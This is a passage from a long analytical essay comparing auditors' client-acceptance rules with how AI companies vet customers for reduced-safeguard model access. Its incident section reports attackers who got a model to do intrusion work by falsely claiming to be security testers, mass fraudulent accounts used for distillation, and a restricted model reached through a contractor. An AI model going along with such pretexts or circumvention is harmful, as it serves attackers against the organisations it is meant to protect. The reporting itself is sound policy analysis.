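The experiment can't establish that having someone other than the client pay auditors is enough to make them tell the truth, because the plants in the new system got all the changes together. Their auditors also earned nearly twice the usual fee, could not be dismissed by the plant, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

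Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If the fee came from a central fund but plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would still attract business. Back-checks would be weaker for the same reason. A higher fee without checks might just add to the auditor's profit, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe.

Two results give some evidence about the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution under that system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors who had recently been through a back-check also became more accurate at plants in the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check those too. The researchers did not randomise either of these, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

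The experiment also provides little direct evidence about accepting clients, because auditors in the new system had no say in which plants they audited. A pollution reading is also far easier to check than a manager's honesty. An engineer can take another sample from the same chimney ten days later, and there is no comparable test for honesty.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The Gujarat package has the strongest evidence of any remedy here, but that evidence is for its three measures used together. The package combined an approver who did not depend on the client, enough money to do the checks properly, and surprise rechecks by someone else, and it made reports much more accurate.

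Some evidence also supports having a separate person review the decision. In work that Parlier describes, Ayers and Kaplan found that partners who review risk for the firm judged a moderately risky prospect more cautiously than the partners who would lead the audit. In a later experiment, an overly favourable write-up from the lead partner did not sway the reviewers' assessment. A separate review therefore helps in the doubtful cases where fees seem to matter most. But the reviewers' caution doesn't show that they judged correctly. A reviewer who rejected every doubtful client would also look good in such an experiment, while turning away honest companies.

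The evidence on partners' pay is harder to interpret. In 2003 the SEC barred audit partners from receiving pay for selling other services to their audit clients. *Consulting Revenue Sharing, Auditor Effort and Independence* (Liu and Chan, 2011) models the rule mathematically and finds that partners would respond to it strategically, so the rule might do more than remove a temptation. Firms have since made changes of their own. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2026) summarised a study of eight audit firms, all of which had introduced explicit pay penalties for poor-quality work by 2017. Some could also take back pay if an audit failure came to light later, and the link between short-term performance and yearly profit shares had weakened. These changes address the delay between winning a bad client and facing the consequences, but they don't show that partners now turn away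 more bad clients.

Sharing profits more widely could make an office less likely to cling to its largest client, but it may also lead the firm to take on riskier clients. *The Association between Partnership Financial Integration and Risky Audit Client Portfolios*, which covers the Big 8 firms from 1985 to 1994, found that firms that pooled profits across the country had riskier clients than those that shared them within local offices. Partners in a large pool have more reason to help each other with a difficult audit, so the riskier clients may have been audited well. A large pool also spreads the loss from a bad client, which could make each partner less careful.

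The other remedies are mostly conventional. One is scoring software, which partners can work around, as Gendron's interviews show. Another is charging risky clients more, which protects the firm more clearly than it protects anyone else. A third is compulsory rotation, which has long had supporters, including three former SEC chairmen. The old system in Gujarat already barred auditors from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, required them to renew their certification every two years, and threatened to disqualify those who filed false reports, but nearly a third of their readings were still false.

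For client acceptance, the closest equivalent of a back-check would be for an outsider to reinvestigate a random sample of approved clients, without warning. The outsider would need to gather new evidence rather than just reread the file, much as the engineers in Gujarat took new samples instead of checking the auditor's arithmetic. At an AI company, the outsider might phone the client named in a penetration tester's statement of work and ask whether the job took place.

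## What would independence mean for a company that sells model access?

Auditors have to be independent because investors and lenders rely on their opinion of the client. An AI company that approves a penetration tester publishes no opinion about the tester, and it can't avoid financial ties to its customers the way auditors must. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models. An auditor with ties like these could not audit Amazon. But if Anthropic barred Amazon's security staff from a tool for finding software flaws over these ties, everyone who stores data with Amazon could be worse off.

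A company that sells model access can adopt a narrower version of the auditors' rule, under which the person who approves a customer should not gain from the sale. If the approval is a mistake, the harm falls on people like the owner of the payroll server, who had no part in the decision. The approver should be able to weigh that harm without losing a bonus for turning the customer down.

Employees' shares make independence harder to achieve. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's planned initial public offering could make hundreds of its employees millionaires. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of shares, and their value rises in line with revenue. Approving a customer worth 0.01% of revenue would earn her about $200, which is unlikely to sway her, but approving one worth 12% would earn her $240,000. Keeping the reviewer's pay and promotion separate from sales is probably enough for most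 applicants, but someone without shares should make or check the decision for the very largest.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said publicly whether sales staff take part in these decisions. OpenAI's form includes a question about the applicant's relationship with the company. The answer may just help staff find the right account, but a reviewer could also learn from it that the applicant is a big customer.

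### Investors, distributors and rivals

Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus in September 2026. As 龙 reported in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, up from 11% in 2023. The two companies kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. They also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it in AI.

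If Google's security researchers applied for reduced-safeguard access, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to approve, because refusing could annoy a supplier it depends on, and a commercial reason to refuse, because access could help a competitor. In the draft, Anthropic acknowledged that relying on a few partners may create conflicts of interest, but it described how these could affect its supply of computing power, not its customer vetting.

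OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft is its most important backer and also sells its models, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

Anthropic has some protection against pressure from its investors. According to its public IPO filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main holders of one class of non-voting shares are "strategic business partners". A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. These arrangements make it harder for an investor to replace directors who refuse its requests. But a partner that supplies computing power has other ways to apply pressure, and electing directors gives the trust only indirect influence over who gets access to a model.

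### Dependence on large accounts

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, although the top five together provided about 25%.

Anthropic's costs are much less flexible than its income. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. But its customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Some were already questioning their bills in June, and *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) described this as a risk to revenue just before the share sale. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep its big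 customers happy.

An AI company can refuse a customer reduced safeguards and still sell them the ordinary model, whereas an audit firm that turns down a client usually loses the whole fee. The AI company is therefore under less pressure to approve in most cases. The pressure rises if a large customer threatens to take all its business elsewhere unless its security team gets access to the model with reduced safeguards.

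### Access as a competitive advantage

Approval is also valuable to the applicant. The June 2026 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that access to models had become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Security vendors wanted to build the most capable models into their products, and organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

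The lobbying is evidence of pressure on Anthropic, though it doesn't show that the company let in anyone unsuitable. A hospital network with old software and a good case for access might lobby as hard as anyone. But lobbying favours applicants who already know someone at the company, and a small testing firm may have no contacts there.

Such favouritism can do harm even if every approved customer is honest. If two equally reputable firms sell penetration tests and only the one that spends $5 million a year on the provider's models gets access, the other may lose clients because it can't find the same flaws. An AI company that sells its own security tools would have a further reason to delay a rival's access. OpenAI's "ecosystem" factor allows such preferences because two reviewers could easily disagree about who qualifies.

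Axios also pointed out that selective access lets both companies, which are considering going public, restrict dangerous capabilities to defenders while making money from those capabilities. These aims are compatible as long as the applicants who pay the most are also safe.

### Opening access in 2021 and 2026

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has admitted an unsuitable customer because of money. This is only mildly reassuring, since the AI programmes are less than a year old, and the failures at Andersen and Marcum became public because investigators could demand internal emails. However, the companies have made some larger decisions about access publicly and given their reasons.

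OpenAI at first restricted access to its GPT-3 API. Applicants filled in a form about their background and reasons for wanting access, and the waiting list grew to tens of thousands of people, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. In November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list and let developers in supported countries sign up and start immediately.

OpenAI stopped vetting people before they could experiment with its models, and relied more on checking what they built. OpenAI (2021) gave progress on safety as its reason. It had models that followed instructions better, a free filter for harmful content and ways to monitor for misuse, and it could review developers' products before they went live. It also wanted more developers to find uses for the models.

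Replacing the waiting list with safeguards was reasonable for a model as limited as GPT-3, and it also helped OpenAI, which sells API access, to grow. OpenAI's announcement did not include figures on misuse before and after the change, which would have been the best evidence that the safeguards were an adequate substitute.

Anthropic made a similar move in June 2026, when it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as the restricted Mythos Preview. The release came eight days after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft IPO filing. The timing is consistent with Anthropic wanting more revenue to show investors, but also with its safeguards happening to be ready that week.

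The release of Fable 5 gives some evidence against a purely commercial motive, because a company that cared only about sales would probably have restricted the model less. Fable 5's protections blocked some risky requests in cybersecurity and biology and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might also go to the weaker model.

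Anthropic also offered organisations that already had Mythos Preview an upgrade to the new restricted model, Mythos 5. An audit firm would treat that as a new engagement and decide again whether to accept the client. Axios does not mention a fresh review, though Anthropic may have carried one out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest public case of an AI company refusing money. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, and the two sides later spent months negotiating the terms of use. The government wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

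In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under an authority normally reserved for foreign adversaries, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) noted.

Anthropic said it restricted use in autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough to be used in them safely, and restricted domestic surveillance because it violated fundamental rights. The first reason resembles an audit firm's reason for declining work it can't do well. The second is a judgement about what a customer should be allowed to do, which is closer to the "wider public interest" that KPMG South Africa admitted it had been too slow to recognise.

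Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) made the broader objection that nobody had elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that a software supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. It added that Pentagon policy already restricted autonomous weapons. This objection has some merit, because an approver with no stake in the sale can still have strong political opinions. But a supplier that declines to sell its product for a particular use leaves the government free to buy from someone else. It is harder to say whether a supplier may refuse once the military depends on the product. According to Fortune (2026), Hegseth allowed six months to phase out Claude so that critical operations would not suffer.

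Courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's two parallel designations, which were made under different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked the government-wide ban and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding it a reasonable response to the refusal (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

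The cost of the refusal is hard to estimate. In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk. Rao said the government's actions could reduce revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic was asking the court for help when it made these forecasts, so it had a strong incentive to describe the damage as severe. By September, Anthropic was saying it had already lost billions in business. It has also warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

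Anthropic still took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Even so, the dispute could have cost it billions, since nobody knows what it would have earned otherwise. A less successful company might not have been able to afford the same decision.

The case shows that an AI company will sometimes give up a lot of money over how a customer wants to use its models. It is weaker evidence about vetting, because Anthropic had already accepted the Pentagon as a customer and objected only to the terms. The refusal may also have had commercial benefits, such as goodwill among employees and other customers, though nobody seems to have measured them.

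Separating the approver from sales would have done little here, because the pressure fell on the whole company. An ordinary client can dismiss its auditor but can't tell the auditor's other clients to leave. The US government both buys AI models and regulates the companies that make them, and in June it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. It also helps review applications for the highest tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. If a federal agency applied for that tier, one part of the government would be helping to judge another. Anthropic could at least record what the government advised and whether its own reviewers agreed.

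### How an outsider could test OpenAI's promise

OpenAI tells Daybreak applicants that "a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access". Because of the word "alone", OpenAI could keep this promise and still count a large contract in the applicant's favour. A stronger promise would be that spending has no effect on the decision or on how long the applicant waits.

To test either version, an outsider would need a record of every application, including the refusals, with:

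- how much the applicant spends with the company, and whether it is an investor, distributor, competitor or government body;
- the reviewer's risk grade and recommendation, written before the reviewer sees any of that;
- any contact about the application from sales staff or executives;
- who made the final decision, and whether their pay depends on sales;
- how long the applicant waited.

Sales staff could still explain what a document means or help an applicant find the right form, but they would have to stay out of the decision, and the record would show whether they did.

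The outsider could then compare applicants with the same risk grade. Suppose the company approves 85 of 100 big spenders graded as medium risk, but only 60 of 100 small spenders with the same grade. Large companies often have better paperwork, which could explain the gap. To check, a second reviewer could decide the same cases from files with the spending and the applicants' names removed. If the gap disappears, the first decisions probably depended on something other than the evidence about risk.

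Customers' later conduct would help too. If the company had lowered its standards for big spenders, it should end up suspending them for misuse more often than small customers with the same grade. That test works only if the company is equally willing to suspend both groups, but a company that favours big spenders when approving them may also be slow to suspend them.

The company could publish approval rates by level of spending without naming anyone. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, so a broad spending band would not identify any one applicant. The highest tiers may have too few applicants for the percentages to mean much, but the outsider could read every file in those tiers where someone overruled a reviewer's recommendation to refuse.

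## What does vetting AI customers catch, miss and cost?

Even a reviewer with no stake in the sale can approve the wrong customer. Most of the public evidence about how this might happen comes from Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its own models. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it can describe only those it found. Nearly all of them involved models on general sale, so they are better evidence of the kinds of misuse vetting has to deal with than of how well vetting works.

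### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computer systems, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

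They made this claim in a prompt, where nobody asked for evidence. A verification programme would have required some, such as a company registration or a client's letter, though an intelligence service could probably produce a registered company with certified testers. Anthropic eventually detected the group because its attacks went on for so long. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic did not say when the operation began, so we don't know how long detection took.

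Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a much larger fraud in which three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Here the aim was to train the companies' own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

A single prompt of this kind could look harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because accounts that behaved alike sent huge numbers of similar prompts. It traced some accounts to particular researchers through the metadata of their requests. MiniMax's campaign, which produced more than 13 million of the exchanges, was still running when Anthropic found it. Anthropic did not say how long any of the three had gone unnoticed.

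The company responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited those routes most. Honest students and new companies use the same routes, so the tighter checks probably made access harder for them too.

The copying continued, and by September Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Accounts linked to Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has reasons to emphasise the problem. But it can count the exchanges in its own records, and the traffic returned so quickly that banning accounts one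 by one seems only to have inconvenienced the people behind it.

The April 2026 incident involved Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to organisations it chose. Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks.

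Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. But The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the claim of access is fairly credible. Tech Brew (2026) dates the access to 7 April, two weeks before Bloomberg's story. It is not known whether Anthropic had noticed by then.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the approved companies had probably been able to use the model, so a leak "was bound to happen". The number of approved organisations is therefore a poor guide to how many people a provider is trusting. Anthropic's later limits on users in its higher tiers address this problem for the customer's own staff, but they would not cover a contractor working for Anthropic.

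### Identity and intent

A provider can verify who an applicant is but not what they plan to do. Providers usually judge an applicant's plans by their past conduct, which can be misleading.

One criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies. The same person had also broken into both companies and tried to extort them. On an application form, the rewards would have looked like evidence of honest security work.

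In another case, a spying operation targeted about 50 organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university's school of computing and communications. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another. A reviewer who checked that student's CV would have seen a promising young security researcher. Anthropic's ban on customers in China should have excluded both students, but it would not exclude someone with the same CV and intentions in a country Anthropic serves.

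Biology is harder still, because an investigator can read everything a scientist sent to the model and not know what the work is for. Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could contribute to biological weapons. One researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, which could help others recognise a dangerous natural strain early or help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic said it did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. In two cases involving toxins, it banned the accounts for breaking its location rules, a violation it could establish without judging the scientists' intent.

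Applicants may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had applied to a verification programme, they could have answered every question sincerely and the provider would still have approved a weapons project.

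Anthropic concluded that automated filters cannot reliably separate good from bad uses in highly technical areas of biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It seems right about the filters. But its own cases include a researcher in what it called a credible institutional context, and a programme that checked only names and employers might well have approved that person. Vetting would also need to establish who funds the work, who supervises it and what will happen to the results. Auditors ask similar questions about an unusual transaction, because the people who process it may not know its purpose.

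### Approved customers can be hacked or change

A provider may approve a legitimate customer and later receive requests from someone else. In 2026, Anthropic found that attackers had stolen API keys from several of its customers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a separate political hacking campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

Requests made with a stolen key arrive under the owner's name, so the owner may have to convince the provider that it was a victim. If a hospital's approved account starts probing a bank's network, the provider should suspend the account whoever is responsible, but the hospital's security team then loses access to the model while dealing with its own break-in.

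Vetting the keys' owners more closely would have made no difference in these incidents. Replacing keys every seven days, as Anthropic now requires of organisations in its lowest cybersecurity tier, would have shortened the incidents unless the thieves could also steal the replacements.

Some attackers target approved customers. Anthropic reports that groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but never got it. A small evaluation company with special access may therefore be a more attractive target than its size suggests, and a provider should check its security as well as its honesty.

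A customer's purpose can also change while its identity stays the same. A team of freelancers in Russia opened accounts with Anthropic between late 2025 and early 2026. In mid-May it began using Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic does not serve Russia, so a reliable location check would have kept the team out. But a reviewer who looked only at the team's work in March would have seen a small software business, because the drone project had not started.

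Identity checks are more useful against mass fraud. Opening 24,000 accounts is much harder if each one needs a physical document and a live face. Anthropic can now require a check when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks will not stop everyone, since the group that wanted the unreleased model also stole identity checks that real people had completed, but they should at least make each replacement account more expensive.

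### A worked example

Malicious applicants are probably rare, so even a fairly accurate check would produce many mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are malicious. A first check flags 80% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, and the provider refuses everyone flagged. All the rates in this example are made up.

The check stops 16 of the 20 malicious applicants and admits the other four. It also refuses 4,999 honest applicants, so only about one in 313 of the people it refuses is malicious.

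Now suppose a person reviews every flagged application before the provider refuses anyone, and that reviewers uphold 90% of the flags on malicious applicants and 5% of those on honest ones. The provider then stops about 14 malicious applicants and lets in about six, while the number of honest applicants it refuses falls to about 250. At two hours per application, the review takes about 10,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people.

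The provider could also reduce the number of people who need to apply. Suppose it opens the less dangerous features to everyone, so that only 5,000 people apply for the rest, including the same 20 malicious applicants. With the same error rates, the results are much better for honest people:

| Procedure | Malicious applicants stopped | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused | Hours of review |
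|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only, 100,000 applicants | 16 | 4 | 4,999 | 0 |
| Both stages, 100,000 applicants | About 14 | About 6 | About 250 | About 10,000 |
| Both stages, 5,000 applicants | About 14 | About 6 | About 12 | About 530 |

The value of the second review depends on what the access allows. In the large pool, the review spares about 4,750 honest people from refusal and lets in one or two more malicious ones. Most people would probably accept that if the access helps with analysing malware. But if it helps with making a virus more transmissible, admitting one more malicious person could outweigh the inconvenience to all the honest people refused, and the provider might reasonably refuse every doubtful case.

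The example also depends on the number of malicious applicants, which nobody knows. A programme that offers unusually dangerous capabilities may attract more of them. If 200 of the 100,000 applicants were malicious, about one in 32 of the people the first check flagged would be malicious, and about 56 malicious applicants would get through both stages.

Biologists have started to work out which requests need vetting. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 542 test prompts and sorted them by risk: 144 that general users should get answers to, 149 on dual-use research that a provider could open to verified scientists, and 249 on the most dangerous topics. The proportions reflect the test's design, not what scientists normally ask. Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, and that some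 models refuse harmless science. If they are right, a provider could have far fewer applicants to vet by refusing fewer requests.

### The honest people who lose out

An honest applicant who fails vetting can still use the ordinary model, so the harm to them depends on how much that model blocks. Someone who writes about food safety may never notice the restrictions, but a freelance penetration tester may lose a contract because of them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards may affect developers and security professionals while it adjusts its policies and filters.

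Freelancers and new firms are at a disadvantage because much of the evidence that providers want comes from belonging to an established organisation. Both companies generally limit individuals to their defensive tiers, so a tester who leaves a large consultancy to work alone loses access to the more permissive tools, even though her skill and honesty have not changed. The rule is partly justified because an employer can supervise its staff and has more to lose. But it treats having an employer as a proxy for good conduct, and will often wrongly restrict people who work alone.

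Vetting procedures can also exclude someone the provider has already approved. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user said they had had access since mid-April. Their work email address did not qualify for the new account security, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one. The user opened a new account and passed the identity check, but then received a message saying that they could not be verified or that the account was ineligible. The message did not make clear whether the problem was the document, the account or something else. This is one person's report, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not give.

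Document requirements are another obstacle. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic accepts passports and other physical government documents from most countries, but not student cards, digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs. Someone whose only passport is at an embassy for a visa would have to wait, and a refugee without a valid passport or residence card might have no way to pass. These restrictions make forgery harder, but they also block people for reasons that have little to do with whether they can be trusted with a model.

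Foreign nationals face different problems depending on where they live. A Brazilian researcher in London may be able to use a Brazilian passport, but a scientist in China can't get access from Anthropic however good her documents are. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity that it associated with the institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few had notable dual-use potential. The ban therefore denies access to researchers on many harmless projects in order to stop a few that might be dangerous. A government might still think that worthwhile, particularly where a military institute could take over civilian work.

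### Academics

Academics can have trouble getting access because of the provider, their university or both. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined 15 publicly documented ways for academic and nonprofit researchers to get AI models or computing power. Ten met the study's criteria on 19 September 2026. Five of the ten accepted only certain types of institution, which shuts out some researchers before anyone looks at their work.

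Two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents found three hidden requirements that only an institution could meet across all ten programmes, where Lavinda had expected many. The programmes were generally clear about who could apply but much less clear about what happened next. Six did not state how long access would last. In eight or nine, depending on the reading, the public terms did not establish that a researcher could go straight from an award to the intended work. The two readings often disagreed on this point, so the figure is less reliable than those for institution type and duration.

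The study also followed one award at a US university. A researcher had received a workspace for 25 people and wanted supervised students to use it with public or otherwise unrestricted scientific information. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. The researcher did so and received an automatic ticket. The university had not replied eighteen days later, or by the time the paper came out.

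Lavinda was the researcher in that case, and one university can't show how common such delays are. Most of the ten programmes also offered credits or seats rather than reduced safeguards. But an academic may need more than a provider's approval. A provider that counts approvals would record this one as a success, although the planned work had not been cleared to start.

According to Lavinda's data, access under Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk use. This is encouraging because it comes closer to an auditor's yearly continuance decision than anything in the public rules of the cybersecurity programmes. Renewing access also means more paperwork, which will burden a small laboratory more than a drug company with a compliance department.

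### Identity documents as a security risk

To pass an identity check, a customer has to hand over information that a thief would want. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, Anthropic may collect data including an image of the user's identity document, the document's number and the user's date of birth. Users objected when the company updated its privacy policy to cover this data.

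Persona collects and stores the documents and selfies. Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems, train models on them or let its suppliers use them for marketing. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona when they need to, for example to review an appeal. The company may have to disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand.

Keeping the images away from Anthropic means a break-in there would not necessarily expose them. But OpenAI also uses Persona, so one break-in at Persona could affect applicants to both companies. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has called the concentration of identity data with vendors a systemic concern, according to ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. The office was writing about federal guidance, not Persona's security.

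The people in these records would also interest a hostile intelligence service. A list of everyone who has applied for fewer safeguards on cyber models would include many people who defend banks, hospitals and government networks. It would also include some of their home addresses, since driving licences often show them. Victims could not replace their faces as they would a stolen password. Criminals could also use stolen documents to pass identity checks elsewhere, so collecting more documents to prevent fraud could lead to more of it.

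A provider can limit this risk by checking fewer people. Anthropic says it is introducing verification for "a few use cases", though ID Tech noted that the company had not said what share of users would encounter the check. A provider could also delete the images soon after a decision and keep only a record that the person passed. That would make later appeals and investigations harder, so the provider might keep images longer for its riskiest tiers.

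### Appeals and second attempts

Both companies give people ways to correct mistakes. Anthropic allows several attempts at an identity check and offers a help form to people who fail them all. People whose accounts it has banned can appeal, but they must log in with the banned account to reach the form, and Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. Even a correct decision is of little use to a tester if it arrives weeks after a job was due to start.

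Anthropic reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about one overturned ban for every nine or ten appeals, and fewer than four for every thousand bans.

Neither ratio is an error rate. Many of the banned accounts were probably fake, and their owners had no reason to appeal. Some honest users will have given up or opened another account, and some successful appeals may have come from dishonest users. The figures also cover every kind of ban, so they don't isolate people who applied for reduced safeguards. Still, Anthropic reversed tens of thousands of bans in six months, which is a good argument for having an appeal process.

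Letting people reapply helps honest applicants, but it also admits more malicious ones. In the worked example with 100,000 applicants, suppose everyone refused after both stages applies again and the same error rates hold. Nearly all of the 250 honest people who were refused get in on the second attempt, but so do about four of the 14 malicious ones. Almost ten of the 20 malicious applicants would then be customers, rising to 12 or 13 after a third attempt.

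The results of repeated applications by the same person are not independent. Reapplying helps least when the rule itself is the problem. A refugee without an accepted document will fail for the same reason every time. She needs someone with the authority to accept different evidence, such as a letter from a university that has already checked her identity. A malicious applicant may do better with each attempt, unless the reviewer compares the new application with the old one.

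## Can a refused customer simply go elsewhere?

A customer that OpenAI turns away can apply to Anthropic the same day. Companies do much the same with auditors. A listed company must publish audited accounts, so if one audit firm refuses or resigns, the company has to keep looking until another accepts it.

### Opinion shopping

The SEC defines opinion shopping as "the search for an auditor willing to support ..." that suits the company but may make its reports less reliable, according to *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*.

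Troubled companies particularly want to avoid a going-concern opinion, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, because it can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a study of about 3,560 US companies with losses or negative cash flow. Managers don't announce that they are shopping for an opinion, so Choi and three colleagues had to infer it. They estimated whether each company was more likely to avoid the opinion by keeping its auditor or by switching, and counted the company as a shopper if it chose the option with the better chance.

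By that measure, 57% of the companies shopped. Only 16% of the shoppers received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. The shoppers may have been healthier, so the 142 companies that went bankrupt make a better comparison. Among those, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the others. The method must count some companies that weren't shopping, because a company that changes auditors to save money will sometimes happen to pick one less likely to issue a going-concern opinion.

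A company in decline that switches auditors and gets the same opinion as before may have succeeded, since it would normally expect a worse one each year. Older studies had concluded that switching was futile because opinions were on average no more favourable afterwards, as Michael Wilkins noted in another release from the American Accounting Association. Wilkins's research found that companies shopped most for opinions on their internal controls where auditors competed hardest for clients.

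### Who takes the client next

*Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* found that auditors were far more likely to resign after a client corrected its published accounts, especially if the correction involved fraud. Companies with more severe corrections then tended to hire smaller auditors.

Catanach and colleagues (2011), in *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations*, followed companies whose auditor had resigned to their next auditor. The largest firms were choosier, and considered the timing of the resignation and their own expertise. Smaller firms accepted these clients at a much higher rate, according to Irving and Walker (2012), in *Auditor Resignations and the Importance of Monitoring Client Acceptance Risk*. The clients they accepted were riskier, and later had weaker finances and survived for less time. The new auditors may have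 contributed little to these outcomes, since the clients were already in worse condition when they were accepted.

Similarly, Choi's study found that the audit firms that took in the most shoppers were mostly outside the Big 4, with less reputation to lose and less money to pay damages. Their audits of other clients also tended to be poorer. Careful screening at a large firm therefore protects that firm better than it protects investors, who may end up relying on a weaker auditor's opinion of the same company. Still, an honest company in trouble needs an auditor too, and a small firm with enough time might serve it well.

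Oversight seems to have reduced opinion shopping only briefly. The practice fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, just after the PCAOB began work, and then returned to its earlier level.

### Lincoln Savings, Super Micro and BF Borgers

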